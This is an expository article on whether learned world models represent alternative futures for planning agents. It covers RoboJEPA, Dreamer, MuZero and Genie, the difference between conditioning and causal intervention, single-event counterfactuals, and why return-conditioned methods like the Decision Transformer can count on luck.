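# Whether learned world models represent alternative futures for planning agents

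## Planning with a learned model of the world

A world model is a learned function that predicts what follows from a situation, usually given an action. Robots, game-playing programs and some software agents use one to plan. They predict where several courses of action would lead, compare the predictions, and take the course with the best predicted outcome. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality.

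Engineers used to write world models by hand, from known physics or the rules of a game. Now a neural network can learn one from records of what people and machines did and what happened next. When a planner uses the model to compare five futures, at most one of them will happen, and perhaps nobody has ever tried any of them. This makes it unclear whether the predicted futures are alternatives open to the agent or only continuations of old patterns.

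### States, actions and rollouts

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. The state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including every object's position and velocity. An action is whatever the agent does next. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the true probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. Together with a reward (a number for how well things are going) and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, these form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present state already holds everything in the past that bears on the future. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses this framework to introduce the whole field. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance.

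A robot gets observations, such as camera frames, rather than the full state of its environment. A cup behind a box is part of the state but doesn't appear in the frame. Most world models therefore work with a latent state, a list of numbers that a network computes from observations and past actions and that should carry whatever matters for prediction. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing this latent state with the environment's state. The latent state is part of the model, and the two need not match one to one.

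The same caution applies to the transition function, which is a fact about the environment, and the world model, which is an estimate of that function and can be wrong. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses of the term "world model". In reinforcement learning it has a narrow sense, a learned transition function plus a predictor of reward, while elsewhere it covers almost any general-purpose simulator. The narrow sense is the core one, though several of the designs below leave out the reward predictor.

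To look more than one step ahead, the system feeds the model's prediction back into it with another action, and repeats this for each further step. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. Oh uses "trajectory" only for a sequence that actually happened, which is a useful distinction. The planner is the procedure that compares rollouts and picks an action.

### One turn of the planning loop

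Researchers at Meta and their collaborators released RoboJEPA, a robot-control model, in October 2026. Its planner is simple, which makes it a good example of the planning loop.

The loop starts with recorded actions and their outcomes. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) pooled 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with 15,022 hours of video and 6,692 hours of recorded actions. The video total is higher because several cameras often filmed the same episode. Some of the actions came from people steering the robots remotely, others from control programs.

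During training, the network receives the recent frames, the position of the robot's arm and the action at each recorded moment, and predicts the next frame in a compressed form. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between that prediction and what the camera recorded. Because small errors accumulate, half of the training score comes from rollouts, in which the network builds on its own earlier predictions. With only two-step rollouts, the models planned erratically around an obstacle, and small models often beat large ones. Zholus and colleagues then lengthened the rollouts to ten steps and added sharper images, and performance on the task began to rise predictably with computing power.

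Now the model is ready for use. An operator supplies a picture of the goal, say a block held in the gripper. The planner draws many random sequences of H actions and rolls the model forward on each. It scores a sequence by the distance between the predicted final frame and the goal picture, both in compressed form. If z_g is the goal and ẑ(a₁, …, a_H) the predicted end of a sequence, the planner is looking for the actions that minimise

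‖ẑ(a₁, …, a_H) − z_g‖.

The planner cannot try every sequence of actions, so it keeps the best sequences from a first batch, draws a new batch close to those, and repeats. This is called the cross-entropy method.

The robot executes only the first action of the winning sequence. Then the camera takes a new frame and the planner starts again from there. Control engineers call this model predictive control. They use it because each new frame corrects whatever the model got wrong. But the score that selected the first action also depended on later actions, which the robot may never perform because the next round of planning can replace them.

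Given only a picture of the goal, the largest RoboJEPA model controlled a real robot arm and succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one, and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere. Each plan took several seconds to compute.

A developer can also generate rollouts in advance and train a policy on them by reinforcement learning, instead of having the agent search before every action. As Zhu points out, the policy's parameters then store the result of the optimisation, and the finished agent can act without using the model. Futures are still compared, but during training.

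### What different designs predict

The Dreamer family is the standard example of training inside rollouts. Its classic version, DreamerV3, has a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from step to step. The latent state combines this memory with a random draw that represents what the memory doesn't determine. The model uses both parts to predict the reward and whether the episode goes on, and to reconstruct the observation. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, ran it on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, and *DiffDreamer* (2026) builds on the same scheme to fly small drones. Dreamer-type models no longer need a recurrent network. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers three such models, only one of them recurrent. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in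 *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built Dreamer 4 on a transformer, the architecture behind language models. They trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, with no practice in the game itself. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games, against 11% for an agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated the recorded players. It found diamonds in 0.7% of games, a task that takes a person about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions and that no earlier agent had managed from recordings alone.

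MuZero, from Google DeepMind, does not reconstruct observations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames the issue as whether a model used for planning must predict the real next observation or only the quantities that the search needs. MuZero is trained to predict the reward, the value (the total reward to expect from here on) and the policy (which actions look promising). A tree search then branches on possible actions and concentrates on the promising branches. Zidan and colleagues credit the system with superhuman play in several domains without access to the rules. Its latent state need not capture what the board looks like, so two different positions that lead to the same rewards could share a latent state without harming MuZero's planning.

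RoboJEPA belongs to a third group, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), an idea from Yann LeCun. An encoder turns each frame into features, and the model predicts the features of the next frame, without predicting pixels or reward. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the group by its only training signal, the prediction error in feature space. An encoder can reduce this error to zero by giving every frame the same features, but the predictions are then useless. This is one reason to start from a trained encoder and keep it fixed, as RoboJEPA does. Planning in feature space is also faster than planning in pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that an earlier Meta model of this type took about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about four minutes in pixels.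 Terver and colleagues also give a simple example of two futures predicted from the same present. They start with a robot arm at a cup and roll the model out twice, once with the action "open and move up" and once with "close and move up". In a good model, the cup stays on the table in the first rollout and rises in the second.

Interactive video models, by contrast, draw everything. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, announced Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates a scene at 24 frames per second while a user moves through it. Its successor, Genie 4, went to selected testers on 27 October 2026 and to paying subscribers on 18 November, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). A continuous session lasts about a minute, and objects can drift or change appearance after long exploration. Models like these contain no planner, so the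 planning has to come from somewhere else. Jackson (2025), in *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, quotes Google as saying that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. In one of Google's Genie 4 demonstrations, a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, split a task into steps and passed them on as text, and Genie 4 drew a humanoid robot playing checkers.

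Language models can also do the predicting themselves. A language model can learn to continue an episode written as text, with alternating observations and actions. Zhu explains that the model works as a policy when it predicts the next action after an observation, and as a world model when it predicts the outcome of an action. WebDreamer, a system for browsing the web, uses a language model as a world model to describe what would follow from a click before the agent clicks. Some robot models do something similar with images, generating future frames together with the robot's own actions. Zhu cautions that for all of these models, ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches.

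### Sokoban and the push into the corner

Sokoban, a small puzzle game, makes the consequences of a wrong prediction easier to describe. The player walks around a warehouse on a square grid and must push every box onto a marked target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull boxes or push two at once. The state is just the positions of the player and the boxes, and the transition function is deterministic.

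Suppose the player pushes a box into a corner that is not a target. The box can't be pushed out again, because walls block the squares where the player would have to stand. If there are as many targets as boxes, as is usual, the puzzle is now unsolvable, although the player can keep walking around and pushing the other boxes indefinitely. The next frame shows that the box has moved one square, but nothing in it marks the puzzle as unsolvable.

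A state is reachable from another if some sequence of actions leads to it with positive probability. An action is irreversible if it makes a previously reachable state unreachable. The corner push is irreversible because the solved puzzle was reachable before it but not after. In a game without chance, we can test whether an action is irreversible by checking only whether the player can return to the position before it. If so, the player can still reach everything that was reachable from that position by going back first. If not, that position has itself become unreachable.

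An irreversible move can be a good one. Pushing a box into a corner is irreversible, but it may win the game if the corner is a target. Whether a move can be undone also depends on where it is made. A push to the right is final if it leaves the box in a corner, but on open floor the player can walk around the box and push it back. An environment is called communicating if every state can be reached from every other, and nothing an agent does in such an environment is irreversible. Without boxes, the game is communicating, because the player can walk between any two of the squares they can reach.

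If the logged data come from good players, who hardly ever push a box into a bare corner, they may contain no examples of the push for which a planner most needs a correct prediction. Training rewarded the model only for matching recorded outcomes. The model may still predict this push correctly if it has learned the general rule for pushing from other squares. It may also be badly wrong, because similar positions in the records nearly always lead to a solved puzzle. Zhu notes that a predictor without action inputs averages over the behaviour in its data. Here such a predictor would forecast success. A model that takes the action as input can do better, but only if the action changes its prediction.

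The planner uses a model learned from the actions agents took to judge actions they did not take. Whether that works depends partly on what "alternative" means. It can refer to what usually follows when a player is observed making a push, what would follow if an outside intervention set the push, written do(push) in causal theory, or what would have followed in yesterday's game if the player had made the push and everything else had stayed the same. A fork in a tree of futures may represent a choice, a chance event, or a forecast of the agent's own later behaviour. Philosophers have also long disagreed about what it takes for an agent that will in fact do one thing to be able to do another. A model can be sound in one of these senses and worthless in another, so this section takes them in turn, beginning with the difference between observing an action and setting it.

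## Predicting, intervening and asking what would have happened

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use a hockey player with the puck to separate several questions that sound nearly alike. A spectator might wonder what usually happens next from this position. Players sometimes shoot from here and sometimes pass, so the answer mixes the two in whatever proportions the recorded players chose them:

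P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

Here π(a | s) is the share of recorded players who took action a in state s. If players start shooting more often, this forecast changes, even though the puck and the ice behave as before.

The player has to decide whether to shoot, and for that the habits of other players are beside the point. What matters is

P(s′ | s, do(a)),

the probability of each next state if something from outside sets the action to a. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To work it out, we write down what causes what, delete everything that normally determines the action, put a in its place and leave the rest alone. People who visit a doctor are often ill, so P(ill | visit) is high. But sending somebody to the doctor doesn't make them ill, so P(ill | do(visit)) is just P(ill).

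After the game the player may wonder about something else. They passed, and the team failed to score. Would a shot have gone in, with the goalkeeper leaning the way he was leaning and the ice as rough as it was? Let ε stand for all such circumstances, the ones that affect the outcome but appear in neither s nor a. The next state is then some function F(s, a, ε). P(s′ | s, do(a)) averages over every value ε might take, whereas the question after the game keeps the value that actually occurred:

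F(s, a′, ε), given that F(s, a, ε) = y,

where a is the action taken, y is what came of it, and a′ is the alternative.

Papers on world models sometimes also use "counterfactual" for the plain do(a) question. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this looser sense throughout, and notes that the strict sense would also require inferring the ε that actually occurred and holding it fixed. The term "single-event counterfactual" refers only to the strict sense.

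A world model with an action input learns something slightly different from prediction, intervention and counterfactuals. From logged data it learns P(s′ | s, a), the distribution of next states that followed when somebody took action a in state s. This often equals P(s′ | s, do(a)), but when the two differ, a planner that relies on the model can make serious mistakes.

### The prize and the frog

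*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, gives a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The prize is in box θ, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows θ always opens that box. Somebody records which box the expert opened (a) and what was inside (o), but not what the expert knew.

Every record ends with a prize. A model fitted to these records has P(a = 1) = P(a = 2) = 1/2, since the expert opens each box half the time, and P(prize | a) = 1. This is a perfect forecast of the expert, because the prize is always in the box the expert opens.

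Now we let the model choose a box, without knowing θ. It draws box 1 at random and treats the draw like any other recorded action. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

so the model predicts the prize with certainty. Had it drawn box 2, the same calculation would have put the prize in box 2 with certainty. A planner comparing the two actions would find them equally good and expect to win every time. It would win half the time.

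Under an intervention the calculation changes in one place. The factor P(a | θ), which describes how the expert's choice depends on the prize, gives way to a choice that doesn't depend on θ at all. That factor then cancels from Bayes' rule, and P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2. So for either box

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The problem arises because θ influences both the expert's choice and the contents of the opened box. Statisticians call a hidden common cause like this a confounder. The expert's choice is good evidence about θ because θ influenced it, but the model's own random draw is not, because θ had no effect on that draw. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for a system's mistake of treating its own action as evidence about the world.

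We can't tell from the records alone which calculation is right. Suppose the host in a different game waits for the player to open a box and then slips the prize into it. The records would be the same, but the choice would now cause the location of the prize, and P(prize | do(a)) would be 1. To evaluate an intervention, we need to know the direction of causation, which isn't in the table of frequencies.

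The same thing can happen with a move that can't be undone. Suppose that in Sokoban the recordings don't show which squares are targets, though the players could see them. Good players push a box into a corner only when the corner is a target, so nearly every corner push in the recordings is followed by a solved puzzle. A model fitted to the recordings predicts success after a corner push, and a planner that relies on it will push boxes into corners that aren't targets, where they get stuck permanently.

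### How a loss can look like a win

Ortega and colleagues also ran a noisy case over many rounds, since boxes with certain outcomes may look contrived. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time each. The recorded expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator who doesn't know which is best, but has a correct model of all these probabilities, must choose machines for twenty rounds.

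Suppose the imitator plays machine 3. If it treats this as something the expert did, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other given machine, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best. In one run the imitator settled on machine 3, which was wrong, and won five times in twenty rounds. In another it settled on a different wrong machine, and in a third it found the best. When the imitator treated its past actions as interventions, the factor of 6 no longer applied, so a loss lowered the odds by a factor of 3. In all three of those runs, it ended up playing the best machine almost exclusively.

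Language models face a version of this, since the words they generate become part of the text they continue. Ordinary training teaches a model to treat every earlier word as if a knowledgeable person wrote it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that states the wrong menu, is corrected, and soon repeats the error because it took its own sentence as evidence about the menu. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text is informative about the hidden facts, and large otherwise.

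Some planners condition on the goal, meaning they assume the task has succeeded and infer which actions probably came before. This runs into the same problem, because wanting success is no evidence that the hidden circumstances favour it. RoboJEPA's planning loop avoids this particular error because it uses the goal picture only to score rollouts. Like goal-conditioned planners, models that predict their own later actions can make this error.

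### When conditioning does no harm

Reinforcement learning usually avoids this error, and would hardly work otherwise. Ortega and colleagues explain that the agent normally stands outside the probability model. Its action is an index, a label that picks one distribution of outcomes from a family with one for each action. Because an index has no causes, choosing one can't be evidence about anything hidden.

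Labelling the boxes 1 and 2 doesn't change the expert's records, though, so a network trained on them will still predict a prize every time. The ordinary learner avoids this mistake because it gathers its own data. If it opens boxes without knowing θ, it finds a frog half the time, so it estimates P(prize | a) as 1/2 without needing a causal theory.

Schulte and Poupart make this precise. If the evidence x includes every direct cause of the action, then

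P(y | x, do(a)) = P(y | x, a).

An agent learning online, from its own actions, meets the condition as long as it knows what its actions depended on. So does a learner that can observe everything that influenced the actions of the person who produced the data. For example, the first stage of AlphaGo's training used recorded games between Go masters, and because both players see the whole board, the masters had no information about the position that was hidden from the learner. Problems can arise when the data come from someone whose policy differs from the learner's and who sees more of the world than the learner does. A driving program might receive the positions and speeds of other cars, while the human demonstrator also watched the tail light of the car in front. A later paper, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), uses a test based on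 whether the learner could itself carry out the policy behind the data. The driving program fails this test because it can't follow the rule "brake when the tail light comes on" without seeing tail lights.

For world models, Yu and colleagues reduce this to two conditions. Nothing hidden from the model may influence both the recorded action and what follows, and the records must contain the actions that the planner will compare. Simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups satisfy the first condition, because the log holds everything the controller received. Video of people generally doesn't. It contains no recorded actions, so a second network has to estimate them from the frames, and the people knew things that the camera missed. It is also unclear whether many robot logs satisfy the condition. People remotely controlled some of the robots in RoboJEPA's training data, and whether they saw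 or felt more than the log contains depends on each laboratory's set-up.

The second condition can hold while the first fails. *Counterfactual World Models* (Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden quantity S is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome always equals S regardless of the action. An operator who can sense S chooses the action with the same sign nine times out of ten. The average recorded outcome is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 after action +1 and −0.8 after action −1. Both actions occur often in the records, but a model that fits them perfectly predicts that the action has a large effect when its true effect is zero.

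A developer who tests the model on held-out records from the same operator will find nothing wrong, because the same association holds there. *Do-JEPA* (2026) argues that when the operator's choice and the scene share a hidden cause, joint-embedding models like RoboJEPA can fit the logs by crediting the wrong variable, and the prediction error doesn't reveal the mistake. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) analyses how, in agents made of several language-model modules, a mismatch between conditioning and intervening at one module can spread to the others along several causal paths.

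More logs don't solve this problem. If the log shows the expert opening box 1 but the learner picks box 2 during training, the rest of that log no longer applies. Switching to another log that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was probably in a different place in that episode. Ortega and colleagues have a remedy when the expert is still available. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done, training pushes the learner towards the expert's answer, and the episode continues from the learner's own action. A network trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions. Without the expert, one needs assumptions about the hidden cause, or new trials in which somebody sets the actions.

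Schulte and Poupart assume that an agent that gathers its own data knows what its actions depend on. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents whose inclinations respond to something they haven't identified. What such an agent was about to do is then a clue to that unidentified factor. The agent should note its inclination i before acting on it, and value each action a by how well a turns out on occasions when it was inclined towards i. In these settings, strategies of this kind consistently beat standard online learning. How often an artificial agent's inclination is informative depends on how engineers build the agent. The inclination adds no information if a program computes its action from inputs that the world model also receives, plus a random number, but it might if the policy receives a sensor reading that the world model doesn't.

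### One event and its own luck

Randomised actions and enough data solve the problem of getting from P(s′ | s, a) to P(s′ | s, do(a)). A counterfactual about a single event is harder. Balestriero and colleagues proved in November 2026 that no amount of the usual kind of data is enough to answer it.

Their simplest case has two actions, a and a′, and a hidden number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outcomes under each action. We compare two worlds in which Y(a) = U. In the first, Y(a′) is also U, and in the second it is 1 − U.

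Experimenters in either world could try each action a million times, at random and without confounding, and they would find outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1 under both a and a′. The two worlds therefore produce identical data. But if a led to 0.9 on one occasion, a′ would have led to 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second, and the data don't favour either answer.

Someone who has to guess and wants to limit the error in the worse of the two worlds can do no better than 0.5. Over many events, the average squared error of that guess is 1/12, which equals the variance of the outcome, so a person who hadn't seen the 0.9 would do equally well.

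Two generative video models could fit all the data in the world equally well and still disagree about what would have happened yesterday under a different action. Such a model produces each outcome from a random number u, so we can work out which u would have given the observed outcome, keep it, and change the action to a′. But the answer depends on how the model matches random numbers to outcomes, which the data don't determine. If we swap u with 1 − u for a′ alone, every prediction about recorded data stays the same, while the answer about the single event flips.

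Deterministic environments are the exception. Sokoban has no equivalent of ε, so a correct transition function also correctly predicts how a past game would have gone if the player had moved differently. This becomes difficult when the state omits circumstances that affected the outcome, as it usually does for a robot.

### Carrying the surprise over

Physics can sometimes supply what data can't. Balestriero and colleagues start with the example of a boat that meets an unseen current. Suppose the world model predicts that the boat, on its present heading, will end up 2 metres east of its starting point, but it actually ends up 5 metres east. The current must have carried it 3 metres farther east than usual. If the model predicts 8 metres east for another heading, the boat would presumably have ended up 11 metres east on that heading with the same current.

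In general, let μ(a) be the model's average prediction under action a, for the state in question, and y the outcome observed. The estimate of what a′ would have led to is

ŷ(a′) = y + μ(a′) − μ(a).

To see when this is right, suppose that the action and the disturbance contribute separately, so that the outcome under any action a is m(a) + q(ε). Write q̄ for the average of q(ε). The model, if accurate, predicts μ(a) = m(a) + q̄. The surprise is therefore

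y − μ(a) = q(ε) − q̄,

in which the action no longer appears. Adding it to μ(a′) = m(a′) + q̄ gives m(a′) + q(ε), which is precisely the outcome that a′ would have had under the same disturbance. Nobody had to find out what ε was or how q works. The formula needs two calls to an existing model, one addition and one subtraction, with no retraining. It is also the only rule that gives the exact answer in every world where the contributions add.

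The formula depends entirely on the assumption that they do add, as the two worlds with U show. In both worlds μ(a) = μ(a′) = 1/2, so the formula returns y. That is exactly right in the world where Y(a′) = U, but in the world where Y(a′) = 1 − U its average squared error is 1/3, four times that of ignoring the outcome and guessing 0.5.

The case for the assumption is that many actions and disturbances are forces. Over a short time h, with v for the effect of the action and b for that of the disturbance,

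s(t + h) = s(t) + h [v(s, a) + b(s, ε)] + terms of order h².

To first order, the effects of the action and the disturbance add. The two interact only because the action moves the boat to a place where the current pushes a little differently, and that difference takes time to build up. The typical error of the corrected prediction is of order h², while the effect of the disturbance is of order h, so the formula accounts for nearly all of the disturbance when the step is short enough. Balestriero and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case and for small h, no method that sees only one action per event can improve on this error to leading order.

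Several conditions must hold. The difference μ(a′) − μ(a) must be a causal effect, so both of the conditions for safe conditioning apply again. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it confounds the data, and an autopilot that never turns hard leaves no basis for estimating the effect of a hard turn. The disturbance must add a force of its own rather than scale the command. Nothing may collide or hit a limit during the step, and the step must be much shorter than the time it takes the action and disturbance to begin interacting. The model's input must be enough to determine how the world responds to the action, which a single frame of a fast-moving object is not. Adding and subtracting the predicted quantities must also give meaningful results. The sine of a vehicle's pitch angle works near level, but the cosine fails because it has the same value whether the vehicle tips up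 or down by a given amount. Raw pixels fail badly because adding and subtracting images leaves a dark imprint where the boat was and a blurred copy of it elsewhere.

### Results, and two kinds of failure

Balestriero and colleagues tested the correction on world models that predict image features in simulated tasks. A simulator can replay an event with a different action but the same disturbance, which is impossible in reality. They used these replays only to score the predictions, not for training.

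The score is the share of variance explained, so 100% is perfect, 0% is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that. On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a glass of liquid being transported), the uncorrected models explained 38–46% of the variance in what would have happened, and the same models explained 86–96% with the correction. The researchers designed the tasks so that the hidden disturbance accounted for about half of the variance, so a predictor with the full simulator but without the observed outcome reached only 49–51%. When they fed in an outcome from a different disturbance, the score dropped to between −15% and 6%, which shows that the gain comes from what happened in the particular event. A fifth simulator, an underwater vehicle, needed sixteen times more data to reach 90–94%.

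They then tested the models on a planning problem. After one event, the planner is given a goal that a different action would have reached in that same event, and it must choose an action. The experimenters replay the event with that action to see whether it works. Planners using the corrected model succeeded in 35–69% of events across the five simulators and two image encoders, compared with 9–25% for the uncorrected model. A planner with the true simulator but no information about how the event had turned out succeeded in 14–23%. It succeeded every time when it was also given the actual disturbance. This suggests that a perfect model of the dynamics is a poor substitute for knowing the disturbance, at least in tasks where chance accounts for half of the outcome.

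The method fails when the task involves contact. In one task a pusher shoves a block around a table, and the disturbance can determine whether the two touch. If they didn't touch, we can infer very little from the outcome about how the block would have moved after a proper push. Even with exact averages from the simulator in place of a learned model, the correction explained 6%, −16% and −44% of the variance in the block's three velocities, while ignoring the outcome would have explained 20–39%.

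The other clear failure occurs when a disturbance scales the command, as when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of the commanded output. The surprise then grows with the command, so it can't be carried over unchanged to a command of a different size. With this kind of fault on the robot hand, the corrected models explained 6–11% at best, against 41–42% without the correction. A more accurate world model wouldn't help in either case, because the error lies in how the action and the disturbance combine.

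Scaling faults show up in ordinary logs as outcomes that spread more widely under larger commands. But equal spread doesn't show that the correction will work. In the world with 1 − U, outcomes spread equally under both actions, yet the correction fails completely. Confirming beforehand that it will work requires knowing how the disturbance enters, having a simulator, or trying two actions under one disturbance that lasts long enough for both.

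### What a planner needs, and what a single loss leaves open

A planner choosing its next action needs P(next | what it knows, do(a)). A model that predicts P(next | state) can't provide this, however realistic its futures look, because its predictions average over the actions others took. The planner also doesn't need a single-event counterfactual, which holds the disturbance ε at its actual value. The coming disturbance has no actual value yet, so the planner can only average over the possibilities.

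The experiments are consistent with this. Balestriero and colleagues let planners carry the last prediction error forward over three consecutive steps. When each step had a fresh disturbance, success changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, the correction lowered success by 4 to 15 points. It helped when one fault lasted for the whole episode, raising success from 4–25% to 11–51%. A lasting fault is part of the present state, and the last outcome is evidence about it. The planner still predicts what would follow from do(a), but with a better estimate of the present state.

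An agent may need counterfactuals to learn from an event it can't repeat. A robot that handles thousands of glasses can compare the average results of different grips without knowing what would have happened to any particular glass. With only one glass, there is no average to take. If the robot drops it, it can record the loss and slightly lower its estimate for that grip, but the right lesson depends on whether another grip would have saved this glass, or whether the glass was wet and would have slipped from any grip. Schulte and Poupart show that ordinary conditional probabilities can't answer such single-event counterfactual questions in hindsight, even for an agent that gathers all its own data.

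The correction often works worst on the losses we would most like to understand, because they involve contact or abrupt changes, as when a glass slips, hits the floor and breaks. The alternatives are a known mechanism, a trustworthy simulator, or a second trial under the same disturbance. A second trial requires restoring the original conditions, which is impossible after an irreversible action.

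## Futures decided by choice, by chance and by later choices

Even a planner that can predict exactly what would follow from each action has to combine those predictions over many steps. It does this in a tree of futures, with the present at the root and a fork wherever events could go more than one way. Some forks depend on the agent's choices, some on chance, and others on choices the agent will make later, in another round of planning, perhaps with less time or a changed policy.

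Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, meaning the total reward to expect from then on, and V(s) for the value of being in s. At a choice node the planner takes the best option:

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a).

At a chance node it takes an average, weighted by probability, where r is the reward for the step:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, do(a)) [r + V(s′)], summed over the next states s′.

A forecast node is an average too, but the weights come from a prediction π̂ of the agent's own behaviour:

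V(s) = Σₐ π̂(a | s) Q(s, a).

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy problem that shows why using the right one matters. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6, or walk into a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. It then hugs the bear or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away.

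Chance decides which bear the agent meets, and the agent sees the bear before choosing whether to hug it or run. The forest is therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and the agent should stay at home. If the planner also takes the maximum over bears, it values the forest at 1 and the agent goes. If the planner must commit to "go and hug" before seeing the bear, the value is ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. If it predicts that it will toss a coin to choose between hugging and running, the value is 0.125. All four values come from the same correct transition function, so a planner with a perfect world model can still make this kind of mistake.

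The figure of 0.25 matters for planners like RoboJEPA's, which score fixed sequences of actions. They treat every choice as if it were made before any chance event, so the best fixed sequence can never be worth more than the best plan that reacts to what happens. Observing and replanning after each step helps the robot act well, but it doesn't correct the score the robot used to decide whether to enter the forest.

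### Counting on luck

One popular method for training an agent on logged data treats outcomes that were due to chance as if they were due to the agent's choices. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a network trained to predict the recorded agent's next action from the episode so far and the return, which is the total reward collected in the rest of the episode. To use it, an operator sets a high target return, the agent takes the action that the network predicts for that target, and the program lowers the target by the reward received and repeats. A much simpler network works about as well on most of the standard robot-locomotion datasets, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so the method's performance seems to come from conditioning on the return.

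Now take an agent with two actions. A pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 5, so its mean is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. B always pays 6. The logged data contain both equally often, and we ask for a return of 10. Only A has ever produced a 10, so

P(A | return = 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

The agent plays A every time and loses 3.5 on average, whereas choosing between A and B by coin toss would have earned it an average of 1.25. If we had asked for a return of 6, it would have played B and earned 6. But to know to ask for 6, we would already need to have worked out which returns the agent can get reliably, and the method was supposed to make that unnecessary.

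Conditioning on a return of 10 selects A together with A's lucky draw, but the agent can select only A. This problem differs from the self-delusion of the prize and the frog because nothing hidden influenced the recorded actions. Given only A, a model of these records would correctly predict that A usually loses.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that trained systems do behave like this. In their gambling task, the records contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time, but its average return is −2.5. A third of the episodes that returned 1 therefore came from the gamble, and an agent that imitates those episodes earns an average of −2.5 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ ≈ −0.17. The best result they got from a Decision Transformer, across all the targets they tried, was about zero. In a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which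 new tiles appear at random, it succeeded in 57% of games, and training on all five million frames instead of 5% of them didn't raise that rate. The problem had gone largely unnoticed because the usual benchmarks, Atari games and simulated walking robots, involve hardly any chance, so whatever worked once will usually work again.

They also proved when a target z is safe to condition on. With enough data and a large enough network, the agent reaches z consistently if and only if, for any recorded run of actions,

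p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}, z) = p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}).

Once we know the actions, learning that the target was met must give us no further information about how the environment behaved. B's return of 6 passes this test, but a return of 10 fails because it occurs only when the one-in-ten draw comes up.

Their fix, ESPER, sorts recorded episodes into groups. It trains the group labels to help one network predict the agent's actions without helping a second network predict the next state, so the labels should describe behaviour and not luck. Each episode then gets its group's average return in place of its own. In the case of A and B, the episodes with A would get −3.5 and those with B would get 6, so asking for the highest average return gives B. ESPER reached the maximum of 1 on the gambling task and succeeded in 81% of games of 2048, against 70% for a strong conventional method that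 estimates values. However, it needs a decent model of the environment's dynamics, and training its two networks against each other can be unstable. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) followed within months with another method that conditions only on what the agent controls. It too guarantees that the agent achieves what it is conditioned on, but it can't join the good half of one recorded episode to the good half of another. Methods that pass values back through a tree can do that, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out.

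Conditioning on success has become routine in training language models, where developers generate many answers, keep the correct ones and train on those. Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this can't lower the success rate, even in a highly random environment, provided that "success" is the thing we care about. The gain may be tiny. With two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitating the winners raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, because a win is only slightly more likely to have come from the better machine.

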